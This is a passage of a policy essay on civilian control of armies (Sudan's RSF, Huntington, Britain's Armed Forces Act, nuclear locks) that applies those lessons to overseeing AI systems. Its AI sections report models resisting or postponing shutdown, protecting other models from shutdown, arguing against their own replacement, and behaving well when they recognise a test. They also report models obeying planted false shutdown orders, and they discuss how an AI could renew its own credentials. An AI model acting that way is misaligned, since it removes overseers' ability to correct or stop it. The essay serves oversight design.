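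Bashir relied on Hemedti's force as a counterweight to the army. But when the generals removed Bashir in April 2019, after months of protests, Hemedti sided with them. He became deputy head of the ruling military council, so he avoided the demotion that usually gives a counterweight's commander a reason to resist. Counterbalancing depends on that incentive, and plotters can remove it by making the guard a convincing offer.

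In October 2021, Hemedti and the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, overthrew the civilians they had been sharing power with. A deal in December 2022 to restore civilian government included merging the RSF into the army. The army wanted to finish the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. On 15 April 2023 fighting broke out in Khartoum, and each side blamed the other for starting it. By 2025 the war had driven about 12 million people from their homes. Estimates of deaths ranged from tens of thousands to more than 150,000.

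The merger would have ended Hemedti's independent command, so the dispute that preceded the war was about revoking the counterweight's authority. When Hafez al-Asad faced the same problem in 1984, he had two other loyal forces nearby. Sudan's civilians had none, so they could have removed one commander only with the other's help, and would then have depended on the one who remained.

Counterbalancing only partly explains the war. Sudan had fought several civil wars before the RSF existed, and gold revenue and foreign weapons kept this one going. Still, the war fits a wider pattern. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes escalation more likely. The Strategy Bridge mentions her comparison of two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

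### AI systems that check one another

A government could apply the same idea to AI by having one developer's system check the orders that another developer's system issues. The checking system would need only the ability to delay an order until people had reviewed it, not weapons of its own. The check would be less useful the more often both systems failed at the same time.

Suppose that two AI guards each miss 10 per cent of unlawful orders. If their failures are independent, both miss the same order 1 per cent of the time. Failures may be correlated, however. If ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when the guards always fail together, and p is each guard's failure rate, the chance that both fail is

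p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. A second guard would then reduce missed orders by 45 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if ρ were 0.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested fifteen models from nine developers and found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. On the harder set, errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers (0.38) as between models from the same developer (0.40).

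*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. By a standard statistical formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

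The effect of these correlations on two guards that each miss 10 per cent of unlawful orders would be as follows.

| Correlation | Both guards fail | Source of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Independent failures |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | Chen, harder questions |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | Kohli |
| 0.46 | 5.1% | Chen, mixed questions |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | The example above |
| 1 | 10.0% | Identical failures |

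A government might respond by choosing systems that are as different as possible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with fifteen models with public weights. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see when two models would accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a different kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Joint failure depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its being different. A minister choosing a second system should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who made it.

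An older and larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate guards would still help, but less than their individual scores suggest. If two guards each missed 5 per cent of unlawful orders instead of 10, but the correlation between their errors rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the share that both missed would fall from 3.7 to 2.6 per cent.

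Adding many more systems also has limits, because a whole group can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent expected from the pairwise correlations. Because this figure rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Even 3 per cent would be far too high for a police force or an army that relied on the group to catch every unlawful order.

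All these tests used questions with known answers, and none measured whether two systems would both obey a usurper. Developers may train their systems to respond quite differently to a disputed order, even if the systems make the same mistakes in mathematics. The risk of joint failure would then be lower than the table suggests. However, the test questions were not designed to fool the systems. A usurper who knew how the systems worked would look for orders that both would accept, and their average failure rates would then be a poor guide to the risk.

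People also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli reports figures of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on three datasets, using the same measure that gave the nine models about two independent votes. A human inspector may therefore add more than a tenth model would, at least on orders the inspector has time to read and can understand.

The rule for combining the guards' judgments matters as much as the choice of guards. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. A majority of AI guards could similarly overrule the only one that had noticed that an order was unlawful.

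Letting any guard halt an order avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. If each guard wrongly stops 5 per cent of lawful orders and these mistakes are independent, two guards stop almost 10 per cent of them and fifteen stop more than half. Officials who release lawful orders all day will soon do so without checking them. Requiring both guards to agree before an order is halted reduces false alarms but lets more unlawful orders through. With the earlier 10 per cent failure rates, an unlawful order would get past the pair 19 per cent of the time if failures were independent and 14.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 10 per cent for a single guard.

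Several systems with separate tasks can also be dangerous in combination. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) worked by hand through a hypothetical group of five AI agents and found that permissions that were harmless in each agent could together defeat a lawful order to stop.

An AI guard may also lack the motive that De Bruin found in human counterweights, since it has no post to lose under a usurper. The companies that supply the systems do have a stake. When a government buys from several suppliers, as the Pentagon has begun to do, a company whose system checks a competitor's may win the competitor's contract if it finds a serious fault. The company therefore has reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. Nkrumah's officers had a similar interest in describing his guard as a private army. The government would need its own examiners to tell real faults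 from exaggerated ones. If it relied on one of the two companies to supply them, the rivalry would no longer protect it.

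## Professional norms and selection for loyalty

Inspectors, punishments and rival forces constrain an officer from outside. Most officers in settled democracies never test these constraints, because they believe a dismissed general ought to leave. A government that wants more such officers can teach the whole officer corps to obey whoever lawfully governs, or it can promote people who are already loyal to the ruler.

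Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, cites the political scientist Lindsay Cohn, who uses Max Weber's sociology to compare motives for obedience. Selfish gain is the weakest motive. Obedience is most stable when people also believe whoever gives the orders has a right to give them.

### Huntington's bargain

The best-known argument for teaching obedience is in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. He described officers as a profession, with expertise in managing violence, a responsibility to protect society, and what he called "corporateness", the sense of belonging to a body that sets its own entry standards and enforces its own ethics.

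Huntington proposed a bargain called objective control. Civilians decide policy and leave military matters to the officers, who in return stay out of politics. Officers earn promotion by impressing other officers, so they gain little by attaching themselves to a politician. Owens quotes Huntington's claim that a highly professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any ..." with legitimate authority. A minister could dismiss the commander of such a corps at little risk, because the next general would have the same training and the officers would have no party to defend.

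Civilians exercise what Huntington called subjective control when they tie the army to one group, such as a party, a social class or a ruling family. The army may be very obedient while its patrons govern, but it has reason to resist when voters replace them. Friend writes in *Mightier Than the Sword* that the American founders worried mainly about civilians who commanded an army, and above all about one who won its personal loyalty. Huntington himself objected to subjective control because politicians would interfere in military decisions and the army would fight badly.

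The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that anyone could keep military and political matters apart. *The Professional Soldier* (1960) argued that in an age of nuclear weapons and limited wars, even small military decisions had political consequences. Janowitz wanted officers to understand politics and share the values of the society they served. As Blankshain explains, Huntington expected that liberal America would have to become more like its army to withstand the Soviet Union, while Janowitz wanted the army to change with society. Both relied on officers' own convictions to make them accept the dismissal of their general. Huntington expected officers to accept it because they saw politics as none of their business, while Janowitz expected them to share other citizens' belief that generals answer to elected leaders.

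Huntington's version is still more popular with officers. *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together* credits it with preserving frank military advice whichever party holds the White House. A critic in Small Wars Journal (2025) compares it to a deal with the devil, in which the military leaves politicians alone if they grant it autonomy. If obedience is one half of a bargain, an officer may no longer feel bound to obey when a minister interferes in military matters, and dismissing a popular general in the middle of a campaign is one of the largest such interferences.

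### Professional officers who intervened

Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, objected in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professionalism can lead officers to intervene in politics. Officers who take their profession seriously may see themselves as servants of the nation and think the current government is harming it. They may also conclude that only specialists can judge what the army needs, or refuse to use troops against the government's opponents at home. Finer thought civilian control was secure only if officers also believed in civilian supremacy, which he treated as separate from professionalism.

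Germany in 1920 had one of the most professional officer corps in the world. That March the defence minister, Gustav Noske, removed General Walther von Lüttwitz for resisting an order to disband a naval brigade, and Lüttwitz sent the brigade into Berlin to overthrow the government. Hans von Seeckt, a senior staff officer, advised against using the army to stop him, reportedly saying that troops do not fire on troops. The ministers fled, but a general strike and civil servants' refusal to cooperate ended the putsch within days. Seeckt did not join the revolt, but he and most of the officers Noske consulted put the unity of the army above the government's order. This corporateness, which Huntington considered a mark of a profession, left Noske unable to enforce a dismissal.

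In *The New Professionalism of Internal Warfare and Military Role Expansion* (1973), the American political scientist Alfred Stepan found a related problem in Brazil and Peru. Military colleges there had begun to teach economics, social policy and counterinsurgency because the armies expected the main threat to be revolution at home. As officers learned more about these subjects, they grew more confident that they could govern better than civilians. Brazil's army took power in 1964 and Peru's in 1968, and graduates of the colleges were prominent in both military governments.

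The colleges may have attracted officers who already distrusted politicians, so the courses may not have caused the coups. Still, the two cases make it hard to maintain that more professional training keeps an army out of politics. Stepan argues that the effect depends on the army's task. An army that prepares for foreign war can leave most political questions to others, but one that has to prevent a revolution acquires a professional interest in land reform, schools and trade unions.

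Civilian control has also survived where governments ignored Huntington's advice. Feaver, quoted by Owens, found that by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians "did not adopt the objective control mechanism" during the Cold War. They habitually intervened in military matters, and officers became more political and more like civilians, yet the generals mostly obeyed and the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak 2020) describes a Canadian military that has argued for objective control since 1963 and political leaders who have largely ignored it. In 1966 Canada's defence minister dismissed Rear Admiral William Landymore, who opposed merging the three services. Landymore took his objections to the public but gave up his command.

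Huntington's defenders can answer that the German and Brazilian officers were not true professionals. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* states the definition behind this answer: "a military that does not obey is not professional." Under that definition, no coup could count against the theory, because every coup would prove that its leaders were unprofessional. Testing the theory requires measuring professionalism by things visible before a crisis, such as entrance examinations, promotion on merit and years at staff college. By those measures both armies were professional, so the theory fails.

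A scholar could instead measure officers' belief in civilian supremacy directly, perhaps with surveys. That belief probably predicts obedience, but the theory was supposed to explain where the belief comes from. Huntington attributed it to autonomy, but the American and Canadian cases suggest that officers can acquire it without autonomy.

### Promoting the loyal

A ruler who can't wait for a tradition of obedience to form can fill the senior commands with relatives, members of his ethnic group or party colleagues. These officers obey partly because they expect to lose their posts if he falls. Democracies practise a mild form of this. Blankshain reports Jim Golby's finding that American presidents of both parties are more likely to appoint officers who share their ideology when their own party controls the Senate.

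A ruler who chooses generals from a small group will find fewer good ones in it. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, describes a less obvious drawback of selecting for loyalty. In their model, an able aide is better at judging which plots against the ruler are strong, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. A mediocre aide can't tell a strong plot from a weak one, and he stays loyal because a wrong guess would ruin him.

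A simplified example with invented numbers shows how better judgment can make an aide less loyal. He gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails, so he joins only if he puts its chances above two in three. Suppose 30 per cent of plots are strong enough to succeed with his help. If he judges plots correctly 70 per cent of the time, a plot that looks strong to him has an even chance of succeeding, so he stays loyal. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, a plot that looks strong to him has a 79 per cent chance, so he joins.

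| Share of plots strong enough to succeed | Accuracy above which an aide will betray the ruler |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% |

A secure ruler can therefore employ very able people, while a weak one has to settle for mediocre aides. Egorov and Sonin reach the same conclusion in their full model. The result assumes that an aide will join any plot that is likely enough to succeed. An aide who would refuse to join even a plot that was certain to succeed is safe to employ, however able.

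Favouring one group also antagonises the others. In *The Ethnic Army and the State*, Kristen Harkness (2016) found that rulers in post-independence Africa provoked coups when they restructured a diverse officer corps around their own ethnic group. Officers outside the group could see their careers ending while they still commanded troops, which creates the same danger as an expected dismissal. Some of these rulers may have started restructuring because they already feared a coup, so the restructuring may not fully explain the coups.

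An army built around one group can also stop voters from replacing its patron. In Sierra Leone, Prime Minister Albert Margai favoured officers from his own people, the Mende. The opposition leader, Siaka Stevens, defeated him in the March 1967 election. The army commander, David Lansana, a Mende ally of Margai, arrested Stevens within hours of his swearing-in. Other officers overthrew Lansana two days later but kept power, and Stevens took office only after rank-and-file soldiers mutinied in 1968.

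Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines how guarding against coups weakens armies in battle, comparing North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, limits large exercises, routes decisions through himself and discourages officers from talking to one another. These practices make an army bad at complex operations, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft must act together and junior commanders must improvise.

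Iraq's war with Iran is a useful comparison because command practices changed while the ruler and the enemy stayed the same. In the early years, Saddam Hussein kept tight personal control, and his well-equipped army performed poorly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he gave able officers more freedom and let the Republican Guard train for large attacks. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in about two days. Iraq also used chemical weapons, and Iran was exhausted by then, so the new command practices were only part of the cause. After the ceasefire that August, Saddam sidelined some of his successful generals, presumably because he again feared them more than he feared Iran.

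### Training a system to accept dismissal

AI developers try to instil professional norms in models through training, much as staff colleges try to instil them in officers through education. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house MAI models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to consider any violation a failure. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that a model must not hide information from human auditors and, when working on its own, must stop at an agreed point and get fresh authorisation before continuing. The code would also require a model to fail any task it could complete only by meaningfully violating the code.

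Microsoft's approach is nearly the opposite of Huntington's, since it requires obedience without granting autonomy in return. That seems wise for policing and administration. A system that allocates patrols helps determine which neighbourhoods the police search, so a government that gave it autonomy in technical matters would be letting it make policy. The officers Stepan studied also had no boundary between technical and political matters once their job became internal security.

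The draft also raises the question of whom the model obeys. Microsoft's code ranks above the policies of the deploying organisation, and those policies rank above the wishes of individual users. A police force that used an MAI model would therefore have authority over it only within limits set by a company. Hennis notes that the ranking does not change anyone's duties under law or contract, but it would affect what the model does when the police and Microsoft disagree.

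For now, Microsoft's code is a statement of intent. The company was not yet using it in training when it published it. It planned a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and does not guarantee that its current models comply with it. The code doesn't cover models from other developers that Microsoft hosts.

The newest published tests suggest that most models usually stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown orders into records of unfinished computing tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each order came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, models refused, postponed or kept working in 0.8 per cent of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with programmers. Four of the models never exceeded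 1.1 per cent on either benchmark, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on one. Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the order, and their stated reason was that unfinished work came first. Finer's officer similarly disobeys the government in order to serve the nation. The tests covered only coding work, so the results may not hold for a system that runs a city's emergency services.

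Models may also have something like corporateness. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest the models may be imitating human concern for others, or the behaviour may be "something resembling AI solidarity". If this tendency persists outside experiments, it would weaken any plan to have one AI system guard another. Like Seeckt, the guard might take no part in a revolt but refuse to help stop it.

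Developers can shape a model's preferences more directly than a staff college can shape a cadet's, for example by rewarding it many thousands of times for accepting shutdown. Merely telling a trained model to accept shutdown is less reliable. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical about such resistance, noting that three leading models stopped resisting once researchers at Google DeepMind told them exactly how to shut themselves down. On this reading, some of the apparent disobedience was confusion about what the instruction required.

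Outsiders will find a model's norms harder to verify than those of an officer with a long record. The norms are encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, the model's next version may behave differently, and the model may behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

Resistance can also look like advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a hidden behaviour in which a model argues against its own replacement by citing transition risks, sunk costs or irreplaceable capabilities. An honest adviser would use the same arguments if the replacement were a bad idea. A minister who hears them from a general knows that the general wants to keep his job, but the people overseeing a model may not know whether it has a similar motive.

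### Whether loyalty still costs competence

Rulers who promote their relatives get worse generals because few relatives are good generals. AI developers don't face that constraint, because they can train one model to be both capable and obedient. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with the signature check, the most obedient models included highly capable ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and the least obedient was the much smaller Qwen. Seven models from different developers are too few to establish a rule, but the results don't suggest that obedience requires a weaker model.

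Egorov and Sonin's mechanism is harder to rule out. A more capable system would be better at judging when resistance would succeed and when nobody was watching. That skill would do no harm if the system had no wish to keep its authority, but a system that had only learned that resistance fails in tests would become more dangerous as it improved. The two systems would behave identically in every test they recognised, so a government could not tell from good test results which one it had bought.

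Too much obedience is also a weakness, because an enemy can exploit a system that stops for anyone. In trials without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues planted false shutdown orders in files that the models read as they worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and xAI's Grok 4.6 obeyed 15. Qwen, which often ignored genuine orders, obeyed none of the false ones. A military system that behaved like Gemini would be easy to shut down, but an enemy could also shut it down by planting an order in a file it reads.

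A reliable way to verify orders should ease this conflict. On one benchmark, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of trials without verification and in none with it. Much of its apparent disobedience may therefore have been reasonable doubt about who was giving the order. Human officers have the same doubt when two people claim to be president, and more loyalty would not resolve it.

The rules around an AI system could reduce military effectiveness in the way Talmadge found, even if the model itself is excellent. A benefits office loses very little by having its system stop at an agreed point and wait for fresh authorisation. In air defence, a wait of a few seconds could let a missile through. A government whose enemy used systems that did not wait would face the choice Saddam faced after losing Faw, and it would be tempted to loosen control over its armed systems first.

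## Authority that expires, budgets and technical locks

A principal can grant authority for a fixed term, so that it expires unless the principal renews it. Inspections, rival forces and training, by contrast, leave a general in command until somebody removes him. England's Parliament applied fixed terms to its army's authority in 1689, and the framers of the US Constitution adapted the approach a century later. Since the 1960s the United States has also fitted nuclear weapons with locks that make them useless to anyone without a code.

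### From the Mutiny Act to the Armed Forces Act

James II enlarged his army after defeating a rebellion in 1685. Forces News' *The 300-year-old rule that maintains the legality of Britain's Armed Forces* recounts that he removed Protestant officers who resisted him and reviewed the army every year on Hounslow Heath, close enough to London to remind MPs of his strength. After he fled in 1688, Parliament offered the crown to William and Mary along with a declaration that keeping a standing army in peacetime without its consent was illegal. The declaration became the Bill of Rights.

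Parliament gained practical control over the army only after the Royal Scots, an infantry regiment, mutinied in 1689. Officers then had little legal power to punish soldiers in peacetime. The historian Thomas Macaulay later remarked that a soldier who knocked down his colonel had committed only an ordinary assault. The first Mutiny Act let courts martial try soldiers for mutiny and desertion and sentence them to death. It lasted only about seven months, so a king who wanted to keep the army disciplined would have to keep asking Parliament to renew these powers.

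Since the 1950s, Parliament has passed a full act every five years and extended it by a year at a time in between. The current law is the Armed Forces Act 2006. Mills (2026), in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*, explains that members of the British forces have no contract of employment. They owe allegiance to the king, which the Ministry of Defence describes as essentially a duty to obey lawful orders. The act lets officers enforce that duty. In a Commons debate published by Westminster Brief (2025), an opposition spokesman read out the government's explanation that, without the act, soldiers would still owe allegiance but commanding officers and courts martial could no longer punish them for disobeying.

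A lapse would be a poor way to remove a particular general, because every officer would lose the power to punish, including those loyal to the government, and a rebel would have less to fear if his revolt failed. Parliament's threat instead puts pressure on a king or minister who wants a disciplined army and can't keep one for long without Parliament's agreement.

### The renewal of 2026

Parliament's last extension was due to run out on 14 December 2026. Ministers introduced the renewing bill on 15 January, and the Commons passed it on 22 June. Housing was one of the main disputes in the House of Lords. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that peers defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 in October to demand a minimum standard for military homes. The Commons rejected some of the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords took up the bill again on 1 December. As of 5 December,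 nine days before the deadline, UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) listed no later stage.

The previous renewal was just as late. According to UK Parliament's *Lords debates Armed Forces Bill* (2021), it became law on 15 December 2021, a day after the Lords debated the remaining disagreements. The *Armed Forces Act 2021* forbids any extension beyond the end of 2026, but its wording would let ministers cover the last seventeen days of that year with one more order if both Houses approved it. That probably explains why Mills gives the end of the year as the deadline, while MPs spoke of 14 December.

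The new bill would allow yearly extensions up to the end of 2031. It would also give Parliament less detailed control over the size of the forces, leaving more of their make-up to ministers. The Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a single maximum figure for each service, mainly combining regulars and volunteer reserves, which the ministry says would let it use people more flexibly. The ministry would keep publishing quarterly statistics.

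### Who has to act

An expiry date means that the people who want to keep an authority have to assemble the votes, rather than the people who want to end it. This makes the most difference where several bodies must agree. Suppose the US House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 30 per cent chance of wanting to end an army's authority. Repealing a permanent grant takes all three, so the chance of repeal is 2.7 per cent (ignoring Congress's power to override a veto). An expiring grant ends if any one of them refuses to renew it, and the chance of that is 66 per cent.

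The US Constitution forbids Congress to appropriate money for the army for more than two years at a time. It sets no such limit for the navy, which was much less able to seize a government. Some opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban peacetime armies. Alexander Hamilton replied in *Federalist* 26 (1787) that even the English, who had just overthrown James II, had only required Parliament's consent to a standing army. Under the two-year rule, he wrote, Congress would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote "in the face of their constituents". He argued that an army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so the president and Congress would have to conspire through several elections, with opponents eager to expose them.

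Hamilton's argument depends on legislators treating renewal as a real decision. Congress now funds a large permanent army every year and rarely debates whether to have one. In the British debate of July 2025, the opposition spokesman acknowledged that the order might appear a "mere formality" and promised not to vote against it. He and other members then discussed veterans of Northern Ireland, the Chagos Islands and whether a Labour council had snubbed local MPs on Armed Forces Day.

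Routine renewal is still useful because a legislature can demand something in return for it. The peers who wanted better housing pressed for it through a bill that the government had to pass. In 1878 Congress attached the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as a police force, to an army funding bill. But the same leverage lets one chamber block an army's pay or discipline over an unrelated demand, and the 66 per cent in the example includes every such case.

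### When the law lapsed and the army stayed

The Mutiny Act lapsed for about three years from 1698, during the peace that followed the Nine Years' War, although Forces News writes that the British law has never lapsed. Parliament cut the army heavily in that period, but the remaining regiments kept serving without the act.

The American army had a similar experience in 1877, when Congress adjourned without funding it for the year beginning in July because House Democrats objected to the use of troops to prop up Republican governments in the South. Soldiers went unpaid until November, but they stayed on duty, fought the Nez Perce and were sent against striking railway workers. Some officers lived on loans from bankers. The soldiers expected Congress to pay them eventually, and it did.

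In 1862 the lower house of the Prussian legislature refused to approve the budget because it opposed the king's army reforms. Otto von Bismarck, the new minister-president, argued that the constitution did not provide for such a deadlock, so the government had to carry on. The government defied the legislature, collecting taxes and paying the army for four years without an approved budget. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the legislature passed a law excusing the government's actions.

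When funding lapsed for 43 days during the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Trump administration paid the troops partly with money Congress had approved for military research. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, but few members of Congress wanted to be responsible for unpaid soldiers.

An expiry date, like a dismissal order, works only if people act on it. Treasury staff have to stop paying, courts have to reject orders given without authority, and soldiers have to notice that the authority has expired and care. The date helps them coordinate, because a paymaster who stops payments on 14 December knows that every other paymaster has read the same date in the same law. Nobody has to be brave enough to issue an order. This advantage disappears if the date is in doubt, as the end of the president's term was in Guinea-Bissau.

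A fixed date also gives the agent time to prepare. A general who expects Parliament to refuse renewal in December can plot in November, just as a rumour of dismissal can set off a coup. Routine renewal reduces this danger because nobody expects a refusal, but it also makes refusing harder when it is needed.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A physical lock depends less on what officials do after authority has ended. American civilians at first had a stronger control over nuclear weapons than a lock, because they had custody of the bombs. After 1946, the military had to ask the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, for them. As the arsenal grew and warning times shrank, presidents transferred more weapons to the services, and by the early 1960s the military held nearly all of them.

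Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. Under what Feaver calls delegative control, many commanders can fire without further permission. An enemy then can't disarm the country by killing its president, but any of those commanders could start a war. Under assertive control, only the president can release the weapons, so a single strike on the capital might make them useless.

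In 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. Coups were also a real danger. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, France had a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian Sahara. It exploded the device on 25 April, reportedly in part to keep it from the rebels.

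In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A locked weapon can't be armed until someone enters a code, and its guards don't have the code until higher authority releases it. The lock therefore separates possession of the weapon from the ability to use it. A unit that seized a locked bomb would have something dangerous to bargain with but couldn't arm it without the code.

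Many officers disliked the idea because they worried that a lock might jam or that the code might not arrive in wartime, and some resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted. The locks went first to the weapons in Europe, where the argument about allied pilots was hardest to answer. Commanders benefited too, because civilians were more willing to station locked weapons near the front. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, held out longer. The navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, on the ground that a submerged crew might be unable to receive a code after an attack. In Britain, the Royal Navy argued that locks would insult senior officers by implying that they might defy orders.

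The resistance took the form of argument, delay and exemptions. Feaver later called this kind of behaviour shirking when it continued after a decision. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, made a more serious allegation, that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left it there until 1977 so that the lock would never delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the officers accepted the device but cancelled its effect. Civilians could not have discovered this by counting installed locks, so they need to inspect the locks as well as the officers.

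Locks also do little against an ordinary coup, because plotters use rifles and tanks, which no army fits with presidential codes. A lock cannot restrain the person who lawfully holds the code either.

### Expiring authority for an AI system

Software can put a lock and an expiry date on almost any power. For example, an AI system that allocates police patrols needs access to databases, radios and duty rosters. Officials could give it digital credentials that stop working after a day or a month unless a person renews them. If officials couldn't get an order to the system, its authority would still end when the credentials expired.

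The right term length depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose officials accidentally miss one renewal in a thousand and, at some random moment, lose the ability to send the system any orders.

| Length of term | Chance of an accidental lapse in a year | Average time the system keeps its authority after contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 31% | 12 hours |
| One week | 5% | 3.5 days |
| One month | 1.2% | 15 days |
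| One year | 0.1% | 6 months |

Short terms end the authority of a runaway system quickly but interrupt a good one more often. They also tempt engineers to automate renewal. For example, in 2025 browser makers and the companies that issue certificates agreed to cut the maximum life of the certificates that prove a website's identity, in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. They expect website owners to have software renew them. Automatic renewal makes sense for websites, but in a police system it would turn an expiring authority into a permanent one. Having an official renew the authority every morning without reading anything would be barely better.

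The expiry must also be enforced by something that the AI system doesn't control. If the AI system manages the server that checks its credentials, it can renew its own authority, as Bismarck's officials did by continuing to collect taxes. The databases and weapons should therefore check the expiry date themselves, using a clock and a key that the AI system can't alter.

Governments can make renewal harder to abuse by dividing the key among several people. In the next example, each keyholder is unreachable 5 per cent of the time and would approve an unlawful request 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

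| Who must approve | No approval when it is needed | Approval of an unlawful request |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Either of two | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Both of two | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |

With two keyholders, the government faces Feaver's dilemma, because improving one column worsens the other. Requiring any two of three keyholders does better than a single keyholder in both columns, but the improvement depends on the three being independent. Three officials in one ministry would probably all do what the minister wanted, and an AI system that could persuade one of them might persuade the others with the same argument. The keyholders would be more independent if a ministry, a court and an office that answers to the legislature each held a key. The supplier would be a more awkward keyholder, since governments already worry that a supplier could disable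 a military AI system.

A stop command has its own always/never problem, because it should always work for the lawful principal and never for an enemy. The models that obeyed false shutdown orders planted in files failed the second requirement. Expiry avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a command that an enemy could forge. An enemy could still stop the system by blocking the renewal, so a one-hour term on a military system would give an enemy a reason to jam its communications.

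### Stopping or continuing after a lapse

Designers have to decide in advance what the system does when its authority runs out. A locked nuclear weapon stays inert, which is the right default for something that does immense harm if misused and that nobody uses day to day. But the British army would still be able to operate if the Armed Forces Act lapsed. An AI system could be built to shut down or to remain able to operate when its authority expires, and the better choice depends on the task.

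When its authority expires, a system that selects people for arrest should stop, because a day without its arrests does less harm than a day of unauthorised ones. A benefits system that stopped could leave families without food, so it could keep paying claims that officials had already approved but lose the power to cut anyone off. Air defence is the hardest case, because shutting down during an attack could be fatal, but the expiry was meant to prevent a system from firing after its authority has ended. Control would have to pass to human operators, who could take it only if they had kept in practice.

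The default also determines whether the principal can realistically refuse renewal. MPs can't easily let the Armed Forces Act lapse, because the collapse of military discipline would be worse than almost any grievance they have with the government. Similarly, a minister whose hospitals or police would stop working when an AI system's authority expired would renew it on any terms. Expiry gives the principal more power when the lapse is bearable, for example when the system keeps a narrower set of tasks and loses the disputed powers first.

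### European law and the British proposal

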